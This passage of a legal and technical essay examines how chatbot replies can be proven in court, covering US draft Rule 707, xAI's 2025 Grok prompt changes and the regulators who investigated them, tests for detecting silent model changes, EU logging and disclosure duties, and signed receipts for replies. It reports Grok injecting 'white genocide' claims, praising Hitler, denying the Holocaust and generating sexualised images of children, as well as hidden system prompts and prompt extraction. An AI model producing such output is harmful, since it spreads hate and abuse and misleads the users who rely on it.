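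Other opponents feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, not less. Several commenters said parties might treat the rule as a way to admit AI evidence without an expert. The revised draft largely answers this concern by normally requiring an expert. It does not answer the objection that the rule is unnecessary, and that dispute depends on how often cases like the ones Owens described occur.

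### A year of delay

On 7 May 2026 the committee unanimously agreed to keep studying the rule. The revised draft differed so much from the original that it would have needed a new round of public comment, and the committee decided not to start one. Furman's report for the parent committee's meeting on 3 and 4 June therefore recommended no action on Rule 707. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* notes that this left lawyers without uniform federal guidance.

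The committee planned a mini-conference with AI specialists and litigators for its autumn meeting. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* gives the date as 15 October 2026, in Boston. The agenda was to include the draft rule on deepfakes, a problem that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had encountered. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted the participants to consider whether either rule was necessary.

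No decision from the conference is known. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Ontario is moving ahead with its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The text was due in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

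### Why Rule 707 would not cover a disputed reply

Even if the committee adopts Rule 707, it would not affect most disputes over what a chatbot said, because it would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The headphones customer who reports the "60 days" reply is only describing what she saw on a screen, so she would not need an expert to show that the chatbot is reliable.

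Rule 707 could apply to the same chatbot if she offered its diagnosis of "a manufacturing defect" to prove what was wrong with the headphones. A certificate from the provider would prove the log was authentic but, according to the draft note, would not prove the diagnosis was reliable.

The rule would also add little to disputes over how often a model produces a certain kind of output. A party who wants to prove how often a model copies lyrics, for example, will normally call an expert to explain the sample and the counting, and Rule 702 already covers that testimony. If the expert used another model to sort the outputs, the court could also examine that model's error rate under Rule 702.

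### Whether to abolish Rule 901(b)(9)

The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), because its phrase "an accurate result" blurs the line between an authentic record and a reliable answer. The note to draft Rule 707 is milder. It says that output meeting the reliability standard of Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to make the output admissible. Rule 707 is on hold, so judges do not have that guidance.

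Abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) might change little in practice, because parties more often rely on a witness with knowledge. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* studies the question using federal court opinions, but opinions can understate the rule's usefulness, since parties often have no reason to contest a routine record.

The rule is also most valuable when no such witness exists. If a chatbot user has died, there may be nobody who can testify to what appeared on the screen, and the family may need an engineer to explain how the provider's system recorded the conversation. A court could still admit the log without Rule 901(b)(9), because the examples in Rule 901(b) are not exhaustive, but the lawyers would lose the example that fits best. It would be clearer to keep the rule and replace "an accurate result" with wording about whether the system accurately recorded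 what it received and returned. Rule 902(13), which governs certificates for electronic records, uses the same phrase and would need the same change.

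## Grok's changing instructions and the regulators who investigated it

An accurate, word-for-word log of a conversation can still lack the hidden instructions behind it. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which replies in public when users of the social network X tag it in a post. One change in May and another in July led to replies that drew worldwide attention. xAI undid both within about a day, so later investigators could not test the chatbot as it had been.

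### A dog show, a baseball salary and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly raised the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a question about another player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Newsday reported that she concluded someone had "hard-coded" the response.

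She was right that the cause had to be on xAI's side, because strangers asking about baseball and dogs could not all have steered the chatbot to the same political topic. But the replies alone could not show whether the cause was the system prompt, a filter or a new model version.

xAI gave its explanation late the next day. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM "PST" on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. California was on daylight saving time that day, so the stated time could be an hour off, which might matter to anyone trying to place a particular reply before or after the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed xAI's code review.

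xAI did not quote the inserted instruction or say when the company had removed it. The replies had stopped within hours, and someone had deleted many of them. That left screenshots, press quotations and xAI's description of the instruction. Without the instruction's text, an outsider can't check whether it would have produced those replies.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its edit history, according to IT-Online. Users had already shown in February why this could help. Fortune (2025) reports that they found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said the company removed the line once people pointed it out.

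### Sixteen hours in July

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt. According to PolitiFact, xAI now instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The change was public, and by 8 July users were accusing Grok of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

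People outside xAI could not see the second change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI later said that a code update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler in posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 PM that day. xAI removed many of the posts, so accounts of what happened rely heavily on users' screenshots.

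To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the replies changed. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines. They told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok tended to join in when a thread was hateful. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two accounts are consistent, since users could steer the chatbot more easily after xAI had told it to match their tone.

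Experiments like these are good evidence of a cause, but xAI's statement gave only the conclusions, not the test prompts, the number of runs or the replies. It also quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, although none of the three lines contains those words. This may be a loose paraphrase, but nobody can check without the full text.

| Change in 2025 | Was the text public? |
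|---|---|
| February: ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Trump | Yes, users found it |
| 14 May: give a specific response on a political topic | No, publication began afterwards |
| 4 July weekend: allow "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7 July: old instructions return through a code update | Not fully, at least one line was missing |

### What a published prompt proves

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison could not find the line about offending the politically correct in the history of Grok's published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the GitHub collection by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

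A published prompt is good evidence of what the company said its instructions were, and a litigant could probably use it against the company as an admission. It doesn't prove that the same text was in use when the chatbot gave a particular reply. The date may also be unreliable, because the software behind GitHub lets an author choose the date attached to an edit. Willison, for example, gave Anthropic's old prompts artificial dates so that he could browse them as a history. An independent copy of the page, or GitHub's own record of the upload, would be better evidence of timing. A provider could also digitally sign a commitment to its configuration when it answers.

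The published text may be incomplete, too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published prompts leave out descriptions of the model's tools, and that the updates do not apply to its API. The institute found no such transparency for ChatGPT or Gemini. xAI says its collection covers the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X, but Grok also has personas with their own instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several personas, including one that promotes conspiracy theories.

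Asking the chatbot for its instructions is not a dependable substitute, and its answer needs proof of reliability like any other output. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, for its instructions, it replied that it could not show them. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault. He also thought a prompt extracted by another user might have come from a web search for the instructions of ordinary Grok 4.

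Other controls can change a reply even if the published prompt is complete. On 8 July xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), which suggests a filter between the model and the public. Web search can also change a reply. In mid-July xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, as Willison reports. A tester who got that name in mid-July may therefore have seen the result of a search that found Grok's earlier replies, rather than a repeat of the 8 July fault.

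The New York Times tried to recreate Grok's past behaviour by putting 41 political questions to its API under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the prompts in use by 11 July moved answers to the right on more than half the questions. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to choose and the July version named the left. This is strong evidence that the prompts affected the answers, because the newspaper varied them deliberately. It is weaker evidence of what Grok posted on X on a given day, because the API lacked the surrounding thread and any filter on X, and the newspaper could not restore instructions that xAI had never published.

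### What the regulators relied on

Turkey acted first, when an Ankara court blocked access to some of Grok's content on 9 July 2025 after replies insulted President Erdoğan. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. The internet-law scholar Yaman Akdeniz said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Saved posts may be enough evidence for an accusation of insult, since the prosecutor has to prove that Grok produced particular replies, not how often it produces them.

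In November 2025, French prosecutors expanded an existing investigation of X to include a Holocaust-denying reply from Grok, which had claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, and the Associated Press got accurate answers when it tested the chatbot soon afterwards. As with the failed replays in *Walters*, the later answers do not cast doubt on the original, which many people had seen and copied.

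The largest inquiries concern images. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photos, some of them children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

That number is an estimate and not a minimum. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, drawn from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in eleven days:

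(101 / 20,000) × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group judged the pictures without seeing the prompts, so the sample shows how common such images were but not what users had asked for. A regulator would also need the prompts to decide whether X's safeguards failed or whether users found elaborate ways around them.

The French prosecutors widened their investigation to cover the images and searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Internal messages, unlike saved posts, could show what employees knew when they changed the product. In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Even a complete set of Grok's outputs would do little to prove that motive.

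Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a company to perform a test and show officials the results remotely. On 14 January, X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Any later test would be of a different product unless X restored the earlier settings. In early February, Ofcom was still gathering evidence.

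The European Commission acted earlier to protect the records, ordering X on 8 January to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The retention order can't restore replies deleted the previous summer, and the Commission still has to request or seize the records it wants to read. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, four weeks before the order's original end date.

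The Commission may rely less on individual outputs than the other authorities do, because the Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed assesses Grok. One classes the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X could answer that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that it is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X can hardly dispute the authenticity of its own reports, and later changes to Grok don't affect them.

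The Commission has not punished X over Grok so far. Its 120 million euro fine in late 2025 followed an older investigation. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine concerned matters such as misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging it in court with the US government's support.

### Comparing two sets of replies

xAI eventually admitted its changes. When a company says nothing, an outsider can still look for a change by comparing replies collected at different times. Because sampling alone makes replies differ, the comparison has to be statistical.

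Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a method that needs only the text of the replies:

1. The tester picks a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. The tester collects about ten replies per prompt from a trusted reference and another ten from the service under test, with the same settings. That makes 250 replies on each side. The reference can be a public copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
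3. For every two replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same character.
4. It averages these scores within the first set, within the second set, and across the two sets. It then adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If both sets come from the same source, the result should be close to zero.
5. The program shuffles all the replies into two new sets at random and repeats the calculation many times. If random shuffles rarely give a result as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

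Suppose the headphones shop's chatbot answers in a single number. Four tries on Monday give 30, 30, 30 and 14, and four on Friday give 60, 60, 60 and 30. Within each day, three of the six possible pairs match. Across the two days, three of the sixteen pairs match. The result is:

0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × (3 / 16) = 0.625

A change at least this large would appear by chance 14% of the time, even though it looks obvious, because 10 of the 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four produce one. With eight tries a day in the same proportions, the figure falls to 1.4%, or 186 of 12,870 divisions.

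Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They added watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written, or quantized the models, storing their weights with fewer digits to save money. With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of these alterations, but it was much less able to detect the mildest quantization. In a harder version that compared characters, it always detected a swap between unrelated models but caught only about three-quarters of some swaps within Meta's Llama family.

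In summer 2024 they compared 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, from nine providers, with the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost no more than a dollar. Eleven versions differed from Meta's, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. At a 1% false-alarm rate, chance alone would account for fewer than one of those eleven. One of Perplexity's versions differed from the original about as much as a different company's model did.

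A pass is weaker evidence. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed that it used quantization, yet its versions passed every test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses the same method on unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service.

Grok's May episode shows a more basic limitation. The public had no copy of the model's weights, so the only possible baseline was a set of replies collected under the same conditions before 14 May. Someone would have had to collect those replies before knowing they would be needed.

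### Cheap monitoring and the faults at Anthropic

Continuous monitoring solves that problem if it is cheap enough. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model gives two words nearly equal probability of coming first in its reply. They send each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. A tiny change in the model can then make it choose the same word every time. The researchers record 50 replies to each of five prompts as a baseline, and later checks need only three replies to each.

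Given a random pair of one changed and one unchanged model, this test scores the changed one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for model equality testing at the same cost and 50% for guessing. The test works best at temperature zero, but some newer commercial models don't support that setting.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

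Small daily samples can still miss a fault that affects only some users. In September 2025 Anthropic reported three faults that had degraded Claude's replies over the preceding weeks. One, a routing fault, sent some requests to wrongly configured servers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. If each request had an independent 16% chance of going wrong, three tries would miss the fault 59% of the time. The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests, and at that rate 250 tries would contain only about two affected replies.

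Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so one tester might have seen the fault constantly while another never saw it. A customer who saved a strange reply in August 2025 could easily have failed to reproduce it from another account, even on the same day and with the same model version.

### Why a detected change has no obvious cause

A statistical difference between two sets of replies shows that either the deployed system or the tester's conditions changed. The cause could be new weights, an edited system prompt, a filter, a search index or a different temperature. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers who secretly send some requests to a cheaper model, and points out that honest providers also shift the results through undocumented settings and default system prompts. A tester who treated every difference as fraud would wrongly accuse many honest providers.

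Collecting more replies does not solve this, because two systems with different internal workings can have exactly the same output probabilities, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "30", "14" and "60", the shop's chatbot replies "60" 9% of the time at a temperature of 1. A hidden rule that adds 3 to the score for "60" raises that to 66.5%. A model retrained to give scores of 2, 1 and 3 behaves identically without the rule. A million replies could establish the 66.5% very precisely but would not show which system the shop was running.

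A tester can sometimes narrow the possibilities. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separates detecting a substitution from identifying the substitute, and identification requires a library of candidate models to compare with the replies. If the real substitute is not in the library, the closest match may be the wrong model. The library also wouldn't help much with Grok in July, since xAI attributed that change to instructions rather than the model.

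Outsiders usually need the provider to explain why a model's replies changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used hourly checks and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. When the researchers asked about them, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. An ordinary customer would have to accept that answer, but a regulator can demand the deployment records for the hour in which the replies changed.

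## European logging and disclosure duties

A regulator that demands deployment records can get only what the company has kept. In the EU, the AI Act requires certain AI systems to keep logs, and the new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person ask a court to order disclosure. The directive would help someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot much more than the Act would, but the log could already be gone.

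### Which systems have to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, that needs outside safety approval. Others are high-risk because of their intended use, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples.

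A general-purpose chatbot that answers consumers' questions is normally not high-risk, because that category depends on the purpose its provider intends. But a business that adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants may become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on the duty to log. The chatbot's original maker must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

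As of December 2026, the logging duty does not yet apply even to high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

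Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Chatbots change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, though it is unclear whether a new system prompt, or even a new model version, would always count as a significant design change.

### What a log would contain

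According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a system must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer (the organisation or person using the system professionally) to monitor it. The article does not mention prompts or replies. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits inputs that produced no match, so someone who needs to prove that the system failed to recognise them may find no record of the attempt.

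Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage in June 2026. A European standard that refers to it, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act are presumed to comply.

The November 2025 draft of *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, excerpted by iTeh Standards, lists five typical parts of a log entry. The example shows how these parts might look for one chatbot reply.

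| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 10 January 2028, 18:42:07 UTC |
| Source identifier | Chat service, server 14 |
| Event code | Reply generated |
| Payload (the data recorded) | The full text, or only its length |
| Severity | Routine |

A log could fit this list while storing only the length of the reply and not its words. The list also doesn't name the model version, system prompt or sampling settings, though a company could put them in the payload. Under the draft, companies choose which events to log according to risk and must explain their choices in the technical documentation. A claimant's lawyer should ask for that documentation first, because it shows which records ought to exist.

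VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists the information the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, including the error code, its severity, the failed operation and any retries. The draft also requires timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The error fields suit a program that crashes, but a chatbot that recommends mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas, may not trigger any error.

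*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A rejected job applicant, for example, might need to know whether the recruiter read the chatbot's assessment before accepting it.

### Who keeps the logs and who can demand them

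Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (activeMind.legal). Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years.

Article 21 lets the competent authorities obtain a provider's logs on a reasoned request, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists cooperation with authorities among the deployer's duties. The Act gives an injured customer no equivalent right to the logs. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but an explanation written afterwards is a poor substitute for the log.

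The 2026 amendments matter more for general chatbots. Under them, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises compliance with the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for those built into very large platforms. That covers most leading chatbots, whether or not they are high-risk. The office can order a company to keep all the data needed to check compliance, much as the Commission ordered X to keep its records about Grok. A company that disobeys can be fined.

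The AI Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply hand a log to a claimant. A retention order would still help the claimant, because it would preserve the records and a civil court could then order the company to disclose them.

### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if no one proves negligence. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. The headphones customer cannot use it, because she lost only money, and Mark Walters could not have used it for damage to his reputation. A family like the Raines might be able to use it.

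The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old directive covered products from before 9 December, so neither covered a product launched on that day until a correction in May 2026. A chatbot launched earlier could come under the new rules after a substantial modification, so a claimant may need to prove which model version she used in order to establish which law applies.

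Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and a claimant must rely on the version her country has enacted. If her country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but she generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. She might instead be able to claim compensation from the state for her loss.

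Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This is a large change for countries such as Germany, where parties normally have little access to each other's files. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The court can also order a company to compile a new document from its data, so a claimant could ask for a readable transcript instead of raw database rows.

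The company can also demand evidence if it shows a need for it. It might ask for the claimant's other conversations to find out whether she steered the chatbot or selected one reply from many. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If she sues a shop over its chatbot and the model's provider holds the log, she has to rely on national procedure or sue the provider as well.

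Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
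- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity or another obstacle makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant who argues that the case is too complex does not have to explain how the AI system works. This should help most in countries where courts normally require a high degree of certainty. The preamble also counts the lack of a legally required logging function as a breach of a safety rule. It is less clear whether this covers a company that installed the function but deleted the logs too early, because the product had the required function and the fault lay in how the company handled the logs.

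### Whether a chatbot's advice is a product

A claimant must first show that the directive covers bad advice. Under its preamble, software is a product, including AI systems accessed through the cloud, but information is not. A chatbot company will probably argue that its replies are information. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have been minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

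The claimant can answer that she is suing over software that computed the reply for her and whose safeguards failed to stop it, not over a fixed text. The preamble also treats AI providers as manufacturers and keeps them liable for harm when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. The claimant's argument seems better, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

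Proof of a failure rate could also help. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 ruling about a group of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators with an abnormally high failure rate. The Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to that group, without proof that the individual device was faulty. A claimant could likewise test the chatbot's model version and show how often it gives the same dangerous advice. But chatbots have no accepted normal failure rate, and she would still have to prove that such a reply led to her own injury.

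### Dangerous advice from eight months ago

Suppose that on 10 January 2028 a woman asks a general chatbot whether she can mix bleach with an acidic descaler. It replies that she can. She mixes them, and the gas injures her lungs. She complains to the provider on 10 September. Assume that her country has enacted the directive and that the directive covers the chatbot.

The AI Act does not require the provider to keep a log of her conversation. It does require technical documentation for the underlying model, which the provider should have, but that would not show what the chatbot told her. The conversation may well still be in her account, since services such as ChatGPT usually keep chats until the user deletes them. If she deleted it in February, OpenAI's normal 30-day retention period would have run out by the end of March. The system prompt and the safety filter's scores could be gone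 even if the chat survived.

The position would be only slightly better if a hospital's emergency triage chatbot, a listed high-risk use, had given the advice. The six-month minimum would have ended on 10 July, two months before her complaint, and the log might have recorded events but not the chatbot's words. The directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A log kept for only six months can therefore be deleted when she still has at least two and a half years to sue.

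Who suffers from the missing record depends on how it was lost:

| What happened | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| She has a screenshot, and the provider defies an order to disclose its log | The court presumes a defect |
| She has a screenshot, but the provider deleted the log routinely before she complained | No automatic presumption, so the case depends on her screenshot and other evidence |
| The provider deleted the log after she complained | National rules on destroyed evidence may count against the provider |
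| Nobody has a copy | She will struggle to make her claim plausible and bears most of the loss |
| A high-risk system had no logging function | The court presumes a defect, if the logging rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm |

The row about routine deletion shows the directive's main weakness. Article 9 covers evidence the defendant has and does not require companies to preserve anything before a lawsuit. A company that deletes everything after 30 days may therefore be safer than one that keeps records and has to disclose them. The woman could argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult, since technical complexity is the directive's leading example of such a difficulty but not the only one that counts. She would still have to show that a defect was likely.

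National law can help a party whose opponent deliberately deleted a log. Under section 444 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a court may accept a party's account of a document if the opponent destroyed it to keep that party from using it. Courts could apply the same rule to a log, but the party would have to prove that the opponent deleted it for that purpose.

If the woman had received the reply in April 2026 and complained in December, she could not rely on the AI Act's logging rules or the new directive. The old directive has no comparable disclosure rules, and its coverage of standalone software was disputed.

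### The privacy objection

There is a very strong case against requiring every chatbot provider to keep full conversations for three years or longer. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and suicidal thoughts, often because they can't face telling another person. They also write about friends and relatives who never agreed to it. Almost none of these conversations will ever matter in court, but a general retention rule would keep them all. Hackers could steal them, police, litigants or the company's own staff could read them, and some users would stop asking for help because of those risks.

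The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep them no longer than that purpose requires. The possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor reason for storing everyone's conversations, because it could justify keeping almost anything. The GDPR also gives extra protection to information about health, religion and sex life, and a chatbot provider can't reliably filter all of it out in advance.

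A 2006 EU directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, as a disproportionate interference with privacy. Those records did not include the content of any message, so a law that forced providers to store every chatbot conversation would be considerably more intrusive.

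One reply is to keep the logs only for a short time. Keeping them for the AI Act's six months would limit how much a thief could steal and would still help people who complain promptly. It would not help the woman in the example, and a twelve-month rule would not help anyone who complains after a year.

A provider could also store a hash of each message and delete the text. That would help the woman only if she had exported the conversation, because checking a hash requires the exact characters, and she may not be able to recover them from a screenshot. Plain hashes of short replies leak information, because anyone who obtains a hash can try likely sentences until they find a match. Adding a long random number to each message before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

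Another option is to let outsiders see conversations only by court order. The directive's proportionality test already helps restrict access, and a judge could limit disclosure to one user's chats on one day. Requiring a court order would not prevent a breach, though, or reassure a user who wanted the conversation erased. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep users' deleted chats, and the users had no say.

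The most promising compromise is to delete conversations by default but preserve one when its user asks. Article 18 of the GDPR already lets people require a company to keep data that it no longer needs but they need for a legal claim. Article 15 lets them obtain a copy, normally within a month. If the woman had written to the provider from her hospital bed in January, she could have secured her own conversation without the provider having to keep other users' conversations. But she would have had to know about the right and be well enough to use it. Providers could make this much easier by putting a "preserve this conversation" button beside the one for reporting a harmful reply.

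## Signed receipts for a reply: AEX, web-session proofs and secure hardware

If a provider preserves a conversation at the user's request, a court still has to trust the provider not to change it. The user can also edit her own copy. A signed receipt, a small file created along with the reply, is meant to deal with both problems by letting anyone detect a later change to the text. The signature could come from the company that returns the reply, from a witness to the web connection, or from the hardware that runs the model.

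### Signatures and commitments

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from a text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the customer changes "30" to "60" in a signed reply, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed those exact words, not that the words are true.

A hash commitment fixes a text without revealing it. In January the headphones shop could publish a hash of its system prompt combined with a long random number. If a court orders the shop to produce the prompt in June, an expert can hash it with the same number. The result will match the published hash only if the text is the same as in January.

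### AEX: a receipt from the company

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding receipts to the interfaces through which software sends requests to language models. Suppose the shop's chatbot used AEX and the customer's app could check the receipts:

1. The app asks for a receipt and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. It can also insist on a receipt, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error.
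2. The service puts the request into a standard format, so that differences in spacing don't matter, and hashes it with the nonce.
3. It hashes the complete reply.
4. It signs a statement containing both hashes and attaches it to the reply.
5. The app recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the service's public key.

Since one signature covers both hashes, nobody can attach a genuine answer to a different question. The nonce lets the customer detect an old answer. Without it, someone between the customer and the service could return last month's signed reply to the same question, and both hashes would match. A stranger who has the receipt could still discover a short question by hashing likely questions with the nonce, which the receipt includes, until one matches.

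Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces, so AEX hashes each piece with its position and adds it to a running hash. Leaving out some fixed labels, the rule is:

chain(i) = hash( chain(i − 1), hash( i, piece i ) )

The chain starts from the hash of the request, and the service signs the final value. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes that value. If the full reply is "60 days, but only for members", a customer who cuts it off after "60 days" won't have a valid receipt for a complete reply.

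The shop's software may add instructions to a customer's request before passing it to the model, and a filter may rewrite what comes back. AEX lets each trusted intermediary sign a record of its change, with hashes of the text before and after the change. The customer can then see that the shop changed her request, but not how. A court could order the shop to produce the changed version and check it against the hash, so the shop could not substitute a more innocent one. This works only for changes the shop chose to record.

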